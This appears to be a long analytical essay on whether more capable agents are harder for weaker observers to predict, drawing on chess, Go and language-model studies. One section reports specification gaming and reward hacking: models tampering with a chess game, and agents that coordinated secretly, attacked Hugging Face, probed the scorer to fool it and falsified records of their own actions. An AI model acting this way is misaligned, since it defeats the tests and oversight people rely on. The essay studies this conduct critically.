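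The agent expects to gain from an observation unless one act would be best or tied for best whatever the observation showed. If Ann could find out whether the chance for route 7 was 45% or 55%, she would take route 1 either way, so she would gain nothing and remain perfectly predictable. An observation helps her only if it might change her choice, and someone who doesn't know what she saw can't tell whether it did. So information that helps an agent also tends to make the agent harder to predict, at least for anyone who doesn't have the information.

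*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Her example is a photographer deciding whether to go to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which he can do only in fine weather. Suppose he and a neighbour both think fine weather likely, so the neighbour expects him to go. If the photographer then reads a reliable forecast that the neighbour hasn't seen, the neighbour can no longer be sure where he will be on Sunday, but can be surer that he won't make the trip in bad weather.

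The theorem is about expected outcomes. Evidence can mislead, so an agent that gathers evidence before acting will sometimes do worse than one that doesn't. Good also assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and responds rationally to what it learns, and philosophers disagree about whether the result holds without those assumptions.

### Searching further ahead

In chess the stronger player has no private information, and Good's theorem treats anyone who knows the rules and the position as already knowing which moves win. But searching ahead has much the same effect as looking at more routes. A promising line of play may turn out to be closed because of a reply eight moves later. A weak player has to guess whether there is such a reply, and a strong player can check. (Good himself later wrote about probabilities that change through thinking alone, with computer chess as his main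 example.)

How much a larger advantage in capability widens the gap depends on how often further search changes the agent's choice. One extra step of search changed Deep Blue's choice in its second game against Kasparov. Suppose an observer knows which move looks best at the depth he can search, and each further step of the agent's search has a 10% chance of replacing the current favourite with a new move. If the agent never switches back, it will still prefer the observer's move 59% of the time after five extra steps, 35% after ten, and 12% after twenty.

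Suppose instead that the chance of a switch is 20% at the first extra step and halves at each step after that. The chance that the agent has not switched from the observer's move is then 66% after five steps, and it never falls below about 65%, however much further the agent searches. Most of the gap appears as soon as the agent is slightly better than the observer, and a huge advantage adds little. I. J. Good's theorem is consistent with both patterns, so only measurements of real players can show which is closer to the truth.

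### When the agent is predicting the observer

An agent also becomes harder to predict if somebody might use the prediction against it. Suppose the observer is a customs officer who can block one route a day, and the drivers can't tell which until they are on it. If Cara always takes the lowest-numbered open route, he should block route 1, and her chance of getting through falls from 99.9% to 39.9%. She now has a good reason to pick an open route at random, because her chance then falls only to 87.9%, even if he blocks route 1, which is still the best one to block.

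Ann has an even better reason, because she will never get through if she always takes route 1. Her best plan is to take route 1 about 8.5% of the time and each of the others about 10.2% of the time, which gives her a 46% chance of getting through. She takes route 1 slightly less often than the others because it is the most promising route, and so the one the officer would most like to block. As in rock-paper-scissors, she can be unpredictable in this way without any advantage over the observer.

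A more capable agent is better at finding patterns in its opponent's choices and at keeping patterns out of its own. People are quite bad at avoiding patterns. In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, two engineers at Bell Labs, built simple machines that guessed which of two options a person would choose next. The machines looked for patterns in the person's earlier choices and guessed right more than half the time.

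Good's theorem doesn't cover opponents who react to what the agent knows. Hosiasson describes a face-down card that has a 3/13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). Someone who notices a mark on its back, and knows that only a fifth of marked cards are court cards, should change this to 1/5. But if the other bettors know that she has examined the back, they may refuse to bet with her, in which case she would have done better not to look.

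### Options the observer hasn't thought of

So far the observer has had a complete list of routes. If Cara owns a boat and takes the river, a route he hasn't thought of, then he has given her choice zero probability and its surprise is infinite. He can avoid this by reserving, say, 5% of the probability for "something else", but he still couldn't say what that would be.

Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't think of all the strategies it might use. Cara's boat is a mild case, because the observer will see it's a good idea as soon as somebody mentions it. An agent is strongly uncontainable if its plans can depend on facts the observer doesn't know, so that he wouldn't expect the plans to work even if he saw them in advance.

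Cooling a house is the standard example. If you asked somebody in the 10th century how people a thousand years later might cool their houses, they would understand the problem and might make some clever suggestions, such as building in a cooler place or running water from a stream through the living room. They wouldn't suggest an air conditioner. Even if they happened to draw an exact blueprint of one, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure or how electricity can drive a compressor.

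Showing the observer the plan is therefore enough for him to understand the boat, but for the air conditioner somebody must also teach him some physics. People disagree about whether such teaching is always possible. Vinge compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. In a 1998 reply, published with others as *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, and he sees little reason to doubt that someone could explain a new mind's concepts to us. An intelligent person from the 10th century could probably learn how an air conditioner works in a few weeks, while a chimpanzee never would. Hanson's argument is a good reason to expect that people could eventually understand a superior agent's plan with help, but it isn't a reason to expect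 them to foresee it.

### Rich domains

Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain as well as the agent. A domain is rich, relative to an observer, if it is too large and irregular for the observer to search fully and its known rules don't clearly limit what can happen. Tic-tac-toe on paper isn't rich for an adult. Chess is too large to search fully, but its rules still determine which moves are legal.

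A real game of chess between two people in a room offers many more ways to win. A player could choose moves that this particular opponent tends to misread, distract him, bribe the referee, drug his coffee, or move a piece while he is looking away. Arbital makes the same point with computers playing tic-tac-toe, where a program that got onto the internet might pay a stranger to interfere with its opponent.

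In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit that would produce a regular signal. One of the circuits unexpectedly became a radio receiver and picked up a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. The algorithm was far less intelligent than Bird and Layzell, but the physical circuit board could interact with its surroundings in ways they hadn't accounted for.

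Some writers on AI safety conclude that almost every real-world domain is rich, or at least might be. According to one fairly modest version of the claim, there is at least a one in three chance that a superintelligence would be uncontainable if it could do anything more complicated than report which mathematical statements are provable. Nobody has calculated this figure, but it seems reasonable to be suspicious of any claim that a list of an agent's options is complete.

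### Agents that broke the rules of the task

Specification gaming means scoring well on a measure while doing something that the person who set it didn't want. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes early examples that DeepMind researchers collected. A simulated boat drove in circles picking up bonus items and never finished its race. A robot claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of it so that the person judging thought it had succeeded. A simulated body exploited a fault in the simulator to slide along the ground and never learned to walk.

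The observers misjudged the program's goal in two of the three cases. They thought the boat's task was to win a race, but the program was maximising points. The claw's training rewarded whatever looked like a successful grab. The people who trained the simulated body were right that it would try to move forward, and wrong only about how it would do so. None of these programs was more capable than its makers in general.

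In a 2025 study, Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek's R1, often tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. Older models such as GPT-4o did this only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

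The models turned to tampering because they couldn't win at chess. The trick is easy to understand once seen, but an observer who had listed only the legal moves would have given it no probability. If he thought the model was trying to win by the rules, he misjudged its goal. If he thought it would do whatever got the game recorded as a win, he was right about the goal but missed a way to achieve it. The tampering alone doesn't show which description of the model is better.

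Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the best-known case of 2026. OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work independently on a very difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another through a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised themselves into a hierarchy. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models.

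OpenAI misjudged how its agents would carry out the attack because it hadn't expected them to communicate. It had treated each agent's surroundings as a narrow domain, but they were rich enough to give the agents a place to communicate. Outsiders also misjudged the attack's purpose. One of the independent investigators had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents also tested ways to make the records of their own actions misleading, so they were taking the scorer's likely conclusions into account, much as Cara does with the customs officer's.

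It was broadly clear that the agents wanted to pass the test. But some of them risked failing their own tasks to help the group find something out, so anyone who assumed that each agent wanted only its own pass would have misjudged the goal as well. The agents weren't strongly uncontainable, since outside investigators needed only six days to work out most of what had happened.

These cases don't establish that more capable models break the rules more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of leading models in eight environments. All the models gamed their instructions at least some of the time, and training in reasoning substantially raised the rate. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a trend in the opposite direction on long programming tasks. The models could see some of the tests their software had to pass, while hidden tests checked uses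 that the instructions implied. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. The scores of stronger models, as measured by a general knowledge exam, dropped less on the hidden tests, though no model closed the gap completely.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can know more without having had more training that rewards passing by any means. MIRI also says the evidence on how often models cheat is mixed, but observes that the cheating has become more sophisticated as models have improved. If that is right, a more capable model might break the rules less often than a weaker one, but in ways that are harder to predict.

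### What an observer can still rule out

People who expect future AI systems to be strongly uncontainable often argue from history. People in the 10th century couldn't have foreseen how people in the 20th would solve their problems, although both belonged to the same species. It would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know every law that matters. They also argue that some domains contain many strategies nobody has found yet. Human psychology is the usual example, since many known ways of manipulating people were surprising when first discovered.

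The main reply is that we understand some domains much better than anyone in the 10th century understood heat. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but don't change the nuclei, so even an arbitrarily intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. We have also seen no sign of visitors from other stars. This would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, so it is weak evidence that no agent anywhere has found a way to travel faster than light.

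Arguments that something cannot be done rule out a particular method more securely than they rule out the result. A medieval sceptic would have been right to say that no mixture of chemicals could turn lead into gold, but wrong to say that nobody would ever do it. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN turns lead into gold, in amounts far too small to see, by making nuclei pass close to one another at nearly the speed of light.

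Michael Nielsen made the most detailed case for predicting by exclusion in his 1998 reply to Vinge. He pointed out that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Nobody could be sure beforehand who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but it was reasonable to consider Bill Clinton much more likely than Bob Dole. For the world after superhuman AI, he proposed starting with what physics forbids. The known laws may rule out more than anybody has noticed. In 1982, for example, two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

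Nielsen also gave an example from computer science. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to work out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it, and mathematicians have proved that no program on an ordinary computer can solve it efficiently in every case. He conceded that limits of this kind may not be the most interesting ones, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economies. That seems fair, because knowing that Cara can't travel faster than light doesn't help the observer predict whether she will take route 3 or route 8.

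In his reply in the same collection, Bostrom proposed predicting the future from the values of a superintelligence's creators, and he also made some more specific forecasts. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences were competing, he thought economics would predict some of their behaviour.

But Bostrom acknowledged that we might not be able to predict much even if we knew a superintelligence's values. Suppose we were certain that it would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. We might still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do that, or imagine what living in it would be like. In that case, we could predict even the result only in very general terms.

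The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general reason for doubting long-range forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that we can't anticipate today what we will learn only tomorrow. In *Against Bayesianism*, a conversation with Walker, the physicist David Deutsch gives the example of someone in 1900 trying to foresee how people would produce energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could be a source of power. To predict nuclear energy in any detail, a forecaster would have had to discover this use first.

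This resembles the argument from imitation, with knowledge in place of skill, and it has the same limit: it shows only that you can't know what a discovery will be before somebody makes it. You may still be able to predict that somebody will solve a problem, or what will follow if they do. A novelist can often tell that she will finish a book before she has worked out the ending, and her readers can be fairly confident that it will be good. One of Deutsch's admirers replied to such examples that small amounts of new knowledge in a very limited area are predictable, but large-scale forecasts depend on new kinds of knowledge. This reply has some force, because experience with novelists is a poor guide to an agent that might discover new physics.

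Deutsch adds that a correct hint about a discovery can make a forecast worse. Somebody in 1900 who somehow learned that nuclear power was coming might have predicted that the world would burn much less coal and oil, and that there would be no global warming. He wouldn't have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

Popper's condition for long-term forecasts of the form "this will happen" is too strict for agents with goals. He held that such forecasts are possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive, like the planets going round the sun. The roads to the airport are none of those things, but a passenger can still be confident of arriving because the driver responds to changes. Deutsch himself allows for predictions that rest on a good explanation, and "the driver knows the city and wants to get there" is a reasonably good one.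 But the passenger can be confident only while that explanation holds, and a forecast about an airport trip covers a much shorter time than one about the fate of a civilisation.

### When more capability makes an agent easier to predict

Dan wants to reach the coast too, but he hasn't heard that route 1 is the likeliest to be open, so he picks one of the ten routes at random. He gets through 51% of the time, and the entropy of his choice is 3.322 bits, the maximum for ten routes. If he learned what the observer knows, he would take route 1 every time, as Ann does, and the entropy would fall to zero. If he could then see more and more of the routes, the entropy would rise again, reaching 3.319 bits once he knew as much as Cara. An observer who recorded only which routes people took could hardly tell Dan from Cara, although Dan fails about half the time and Cara almost never does.

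Greater capability removes mistakes, which makes an agent easier to predict. It also makes the agent's choices depend on more facts, so anyone who doesn't know those facts will find the agent harder to predict. An agent less capable than the observer will therefore often become more predictable as it approaches the observer's level, and less predictable once it passes that level.

When the observer can see which option is best, greater capability affects prediction only by removing the agent's mistakes. Suppose a chess player has ten legal moves, one of which recaptures a queen, and that this move is two units better than each of the others on the scale used earlier for Baker's model. A player who moves at random (β = 0) recaptures 10% of the time. This rises to 45% at β = 1, 86% at β = 2, and 98% at β = 3. A spectator who can see that recapturing the queen is best will therefore predict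 a grandmaster's reply better than a beginner's.

Games that the observer can solve work the same way. In tic-tac-toe, if the first player opens in a corner, the only reply that doesn't lose against correct play is the centre. A beginner might be equally likely to choose any of the eight empty squares, which gives an entropy of 3 bits, while a perfect player always takes the centre. If the first player opens in the centre, all four corners are safe, so even a perfect player's reply can have an entropy of 2 bits.

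The gap also narrows if the observer improves along with the agent. If he had Cara's map, he would know as well as she does whether she could get through. He still wouldn't always know her route, because about five are open on a typical day and she picks among them at random. He would guess it correctly 22% of the time, compared with 12% without the map. If she went back to taking the lowest-numbered open route and he knew this, he would be right every time with the map.

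## How well weaker predictors do in chess, Go and language models

You could test whether prediction gets worse as an agent's advantage grows by asking chess players of every rating to guess a computer's next move. Kenneth Regan's work on cheating comes close to this. To judge whether a player has cheated by using an engine (a chess program that ranks the possible moves), he needs to know how often honest players choose the engine's top-ranked move.

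*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used tournament games in which both players had almost the same Elo rating. Regan and Haworth ran the engine Rybka 3 on each position and counted how often the player had made the move Rybka ranked first. They left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

A player who chooses the engine's move 43% of the time would probably also predict it about 43% of the time. As Yudkowsky noted about Kasparov, someone guessing a stronger player's next move can only pick the best move he can find. Players do much the same when choosing moves in their own games.

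| Players' rating | Chose the engine's first move | Average loss per move, in pawns | Average loss per disagreement, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 | 0.24 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 | 0.21 |
| 2200 | 48.3% | 0.092 | 0.18 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 | 0.15 |
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 | 0.13 |

These figures are for games from 2006 to 2009. The third column is how much worse the players' moves were than the engine's choice, by the engine's evaluation. The last column is the third divided by the share of moves on which the players and the engine disagreed.

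Better players disagree with the engine somewhat less often and lose much less when they do. A 2700 player disagrees on 44% of moves and a 1600 player on 57%, but each of the stronger player's disagreements loses only about half as much. This fits the argument from imitation, which sets a minimum for the total loss from an observer's wrong predictions but not for their number. In comments under his blog post *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Regan says that his measure of playing strength correlates about five times as strongly with the size of a player's errors as with how often the player's moves match the engine's.

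Even a player as strong as the engine fails to predict many of its moves. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) estimated in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* that Rybka 3 played at roughly the 2700 level when searching to about this depth. If so, the engine had no real advantage over the top group in the table, who still chose a different move 44% of the time. A 1600 player who became as good as the engine would then still make about three quarters as many wrong guesses as before.

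Some of these disagreements are trivial. *Four Data Science Curveballs* (Regan 2016) reports that engines give their top two moves exactly the same value in 8–10% of positions, and that the order in which they list those two moves doesn't affect the quality of play. Regan's course notes, *CSE702 Week 3* (University at Buffalo), describe a more lenient measure that counts any of the engine's top three moves as a match if it is at most half a pawn worse than the best. Regan thinks this measure reflects chess skill better than any of the other simple counts.

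The estimate also has weaknesses. Tournament players are trying to beat a particular opponent, and might guess differently if their only task were to predict a machine. The data for weaker players were poor too. In *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), Regan called the figures for ratings from 1600 to 2000 "recognizably wonky".

A more important problem is that the positions come from human games. Regan and his colleagues found that people steer games into positions with fewer reasonable moves than computers do. When only one move avoids a quick defeat, any fairly good player is likely to find it. People would therefore probably be worse at predicting an engine's moves in its own games. In 2016 Regan reported that strong engines agreed with one another on 70% to 80% of moves in positions from human games, but sometimes on less than 70% in positions from their own games. The highest match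 rate for humans was then about 58%.

The match rate has since risen, at least in one set of games. Regan used a much stronger engine, Stockfish 16, for University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+*, another set of course notes. At the 2024 Chess Olympiad, the top group of players, with an average rating of 2770, played the engine's first choice 65% of the time. The match rate rose with rating in nearly a straight line, although this group was somewhat above the line. The best players therefore matched an engine far stronger than themselves more often than their predecessors had matched one of about their own strength. The comparison is rough because Regan ran the two engines differently. The rise may also be partly due to grandmasters now preparing for games with Stockfish and having seen many of its moves.

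### Engines of different strengths

Another way to vary the gap is to compare stronger and weaker versions of the same engine. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compares versions of Stockfish and of Leela. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and its versions differed in how many moves ahead they could search. Leela learned chess by playing against itself, and its versions came from different stages of training. The number after Leela's name is a rating on its developers' own scale, which is not comparable with human ratings.

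| Weaker version | How often it chose the same move as stronger versions |
|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 44% with Leela 1600, 36% with 2200, 31% with 2700, 28% with 3200 |
| Leela 1600 | 54% with Leela 2200, 42% with 2700, 36% with 3200 |
| Leela 2200 | 59% with Leela 2700, 48% with 3200 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 48% with depth 5, 46% with depth 9, 46% with depth 11, 45% with depth 15 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 74% with depth 11, 63% with depth 15 |

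These figures are the success rates each version would have if it predicted that a stronger version would choose the same move it would. Leela's success rates fall as the gap in strength grows, though by less each time. Stockfish at depth 1 would be wrong about half the time when predicting the depth-5 version, and the depth-15 version is only slightly harder for it to predict. Leela is therefore closer to an agent whose choices keep changing as it gets stronger, while Stockfish, as predicted from depth 1, is more like an agent whose choice soon settles. Even within chess, the effect of a larger gap seems to depend on the kind of agent.

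Agreement is symmetric, so Leela 3200's moves would also correctly predict Leela 1000's only 28% of the time.

### When the stronger side makes the prediction

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's main experiment used human chess players to test the common assumption that a more capable agent can predict a less capable one, even if the reverse is impossible. They took games from Lichess, a free chess website, and sorted them by the players' ratings into nine groups, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. For each group they collected about 500,000 test positions. They left out each player's first five moves, which people often play from memory, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. Each predictor had to name the move the player made, and the share it got right is its move-matching accuracy.

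Stockfish predicted between 33% and 41% of the players' moves correctly, depending on its search depth and the players' ratings. Leela's best result was 46%. The Leela version rated 2700 was right about 40% of the time whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Versions of the chess engine Stockfish that search fewer moves ahead play worse, but they were no better at predicting the moves of weak human players. The version that searched deepest was the best or nearly the best of them at predicting players of almost every rating. Even weak players often make good moves, and the deepest version could find those. Versions that search only a few moves ahead make different mistakes from the ones people make.

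For comparison, the researchers built nine neural networks called Maia, one for each rating group. They used much the same design as Leela, but trained each network to predict the next move in 12 million human games. Maia predicts the most likely move from the position and the last six moves by each player, without searching ahead.

Each Maia was most accurate on players with ratings close to those it had learned from, with peak accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%. The lowest accuracy for any of them across the nine groups was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted 1100-rated ones. The network trained on 1100-rated players was at least as accurate when it predicted 1900-rated ones.

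Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, repeated the comparison with players grouped more broadly and with some much stronger players included.

| Predictor | Players up to 1600 | Players from 1600 to 2000 | Players over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela 3200 | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
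| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

In the earlier test, the accuracy of each version of Leela hardly changed with the players' ratings. Here, all three versions tested were 7 or 8 percentage points more accurate for the highest-rated group than for the lowest. In both tests, engines that can beat any human predicted weak players much worse than a network trained on such players' games.

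Tang and colleagues point out that an engine "predicts" a human move only when it would choose the same move itself. When a weak player is about to make a mistake, knowing the best move doesn't tell you which of the other thirty he will choose. Yudkowsky seems right that predicting an opponent's errors is a matter of psychology rather than chess. Searching through future moves is the main source of an engine's strength, but it made Maia's predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points. *Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) quotes a 1990 passage in which the makers of a forerunner of Deep Blue said something similar about their machine: "it reaches the same ends by different means".

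Being better than someone at a game isn't enough to predict how they will play it. A superior agent might still be able to predict people if it tried. Stockfish and Leela weren't designed to predict human moves, but Maia shows that a machine can learn to do so from enough examples.

The Maia networks also agreed with Leela surprisingly often. The one trained on 1100-rated players chose the same move as Leela 3200 in 57% of positions, and the one trained on 1900-rated players did so in 63%. Yet Leela 3200 matched the moves of actual 1900-rated players only 46% of the time. Maia probably agrees with Leela more than the players do because it picks the most popular move, which leaves out most individual mistakes, since these vary from player to player. If so, a group of weak players could predict a strong engine's next move better by voting than any one of them could alone.

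### Better predictors of human play

Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Tang and colleagues trained it on 9.1 billion positions, and it predicted 53.3% of moves on average, about two percentage points more than the best of the older networks. Its perplexity was 4.07, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely moves. That is an average surprise of about 2 bits, compared with 5.2 bits if each of 37 legal moves is given equal probability.

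Maia-2 predicted the moves of players rated above 2000 slightly better than those of players rated below 1600, perhaps because weaker players make more mistakes, and mistakes are harder to predict than good moves.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, got better results with Allie, a program that reads the moves so far in order and predicts the next one, as a language model predicts the next word. On 884,049 positions from fast games, Allie predicted 55.7% of moves correctly. Maia predicted 51.6%, even though the researchers used whichever of its networks best suited the players' ratings. GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI hadn't built to play chess, predicted 53.7%.

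Allie can also search ahead, and it searches longer in positions where it predicts a human would think longer. Searching improved its predictions only for players rated about 2300 or higher. Strong players' moves apparently depend more often on calculations that the network can't do without searching, and one would expect a weaker predictor to predict such moves less accurately.

Searching raised Allie's overall accuracy at predicting people's moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, but it raised Allie's performance against opponents rated 2500 from a level of 2136 to 2528. A few decisions in each game probably account for most of the difference in strength.

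Progress since then has been modest. Wizwand's *Chess Move Prediction on M1 first 10 plies omitted* (2026), a web page that collects benchmark results, lists Allie at 57.2% in May 2026, Maia-2 at about 53% and several recent versions of Leela at about 43%. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) reports a 25% improvement over Maia, using simple features based on textbook advice, such as whether a player has castled or controls the centre. Its predictions are for intermediate players' openings, which the usual Maia tests mostly leave out, so the figures aren't comparable.

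We shouldn't expect these scores to approach 100%, because, as Tang and colleagues observe, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling the size of their network helped very little and that the main limit was the number of human games available.

### Move 37

The most famous surprising move by a machine came in the second game of the 2016 match between Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. On the game's 37th move, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever have considered playing so early. One commentator at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to regard the move as brilliant.

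DeepMind's researchers looked up how AlphaGo had evaluated the move. AlphaGo included a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players, which was right about 57% of the time. The network had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. AlphaGo's search then found that the move was good, so the program played it.

The one-in-10,000 figure is an estimate of how likely a human would be to play the move, so it measures how surprising the move was to someone who expected AlphaGo to play like a human. That surprise is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. But there were 325 empty points on the board, and most of them must have had a tiny probability too. If every one had a chance of one in 10,000, a human would still play on one of them about 3% of the time. A move this unlikely is therefore less remarkable than it seems, and this one was remarkable because it was also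 good.

It is also a single move that people remember because it was surprising, so we can't infer from it how often a professional could have predicted AlphaGo's other moves.

Two games later, Lee won with the help of move 78, which AlphaGo had also given a chance of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played badly for some time afterwards. It was the stronger player and had been trained on millions of positions from human games, but it failed to predict the human move that mattered most in the match.

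A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It soon beat a version of itself that was trained on human games and was better at predicting professionals' moves, so in Go, as in chess, a stronger player isn't necessarily a better predictor of people.

Human players have since narrowed the gap to some extent by learning from the programs' moves. In a 2023 study of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that the players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared, and that they tried more new moves. An opening that no professional would have expected in 2015 might be routine a few years later, even though the program that introduced it hasn't changed.

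### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this kind of learning more directly in a paper first released in 2023. They searched AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela is based, for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to ideas about chess. They kept only the ideas that seemed new, in that they explained AlphaZero's games but not human ones. An idea also had to be teachable. To test this, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the idea and checked whether it then chose the right move in other positions where the idea applied.

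In the human experiment, four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in puzzles based on these ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
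| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The average rose from about 24% to about 46%. The first figure is much lower than the match rates in Regan's data because the researchers chose positions where AlphaZero did something unusual. Each player had so few puzzles that the smallest improvement might be a single extra correct answer. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on the puzzles without seeing the solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or luck.

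Still, all four improved, which is some evidence that AlphaZero isn't strongly uncontainable in chess. The grandmasters couldn't find many of its moves at first, but they could find more after seeing some examples. This supports Robin Hanson's view that people can understand a superior mind's ideas with help, but only partly. The researchers had removed any ideas that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the study was unlikely to find any that are beyond human players.

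### One language model predicting another

Language models have no generally accepted equivalent of an Elo rating for the ability to pursue a goal, and they produce text instead of choosing from a short list of moves. But AI companies now use one kind of weak-to-strong prediction on a very large scale. To make a large model run faster, they have a small one guess its next few words. The large model checks all the guesses at once, which is faster than writing the words one by one, and keeps those before the first mistake.

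This method is called speculative decoding. In 2023, Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google reported how often such guesses were right. They used models from the same family to predict the output of LaMDA, a conversational model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The results below are for the simplest setting, in which each model always writes the word it calculates to be most likely.

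| Size of the predicting model | Next words guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 75% |
| 2 billion parameters | 71% |
| 100 million parameters | 61% |

The predicted model stays the same while the predictor gets smaller, so this is fairly close to a clean test of how the gap between them affects accuracy. Accuracy falls slowly as the gap widens. A model less than a thousandth of the size still correctly predicts most of the tokens, which are words or parts of words.

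But most words are easy to predict. After "on the other", nearly any model can supply "hand", just as nearly any chess player can see that he must recapture a queen. The predictor also sees the correct text up to that point. If it had to write 20 words by itself and its errors were independent, even the largest predictor would match the whole passage only 0.3% of the time, and the smallest about once in 20,000 attempts. Anyone trying to predict what a model will do over a long task faces this harder problem.

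In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues compared how well language models predict themselves and one another. They gave a model a question and asked for some property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter or whether the model would choose the riskier of two options. They trained the model on many examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same examples. If the second model had learned everything there was to learn from the examples, the first should have had no advantage in predicting itself.

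The first model usually had an advantage. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted itself correctly just under half the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model, had seen the same data but predicted Llama correctly just under a third of the time. As with Leela and its human opponents, GPT-4o's greater capability didn't make up for its being a different kind of agent.

Binder and colleagues suggested that the models could introspect to some degree, meaning they could learn about themselves from something other than their training examples, but didn't find this ability in more complicated tasks. In 2025 Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models on their knowledge of language and found no such ability. A model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The two studies don't directly contradict each other,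 because they used different tasks and only Binder's group trained the models to predict themselves. In either case, an observer who resembles the agent has an advantage that doesn't come from greater skill.

Models may also become easier for one another to predict as they improve. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Any two very good models will also agree on most such questions because they will both choose the correct answer. But agreement on a letter from A to D is weak evidence that two models would write the same program or carry out a long task in the same way.

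None of these studies varies the capability gap alone over a wide range of tasks. The speculative decoding experiments change only the predictor, but they cover only single words. Binder's experiment uses realistic questions but only a few models, and Llama and GPT-4o differ in much more than capability. All four studies used models that are now far behind the best ones. A better test would use one family of models of increasing strength, have the same observer predict what each would do on the same long tasks, and give the observer the same number of examples of each model's past behaviour.

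### Predicting whether a model will succeed

It is often easier to predict whether a language model will succeed at a task than what it will write. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers predicted how often the model would solve a set of programming problems. They extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and the prediction was accurate, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. This worked even though the smaller models could not solve some of the problems that GPT-4 could.

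In 2025 Lexin Zhou and colleagues tried to predict success on individual questions rather than average performance. They rated each question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge it required, and worked out how each model's success depended on these ratings. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, their predictions of whether the model would answer a new question correctly were right about 88% of the time. This is good, but if a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success will be correct 80% of the time.

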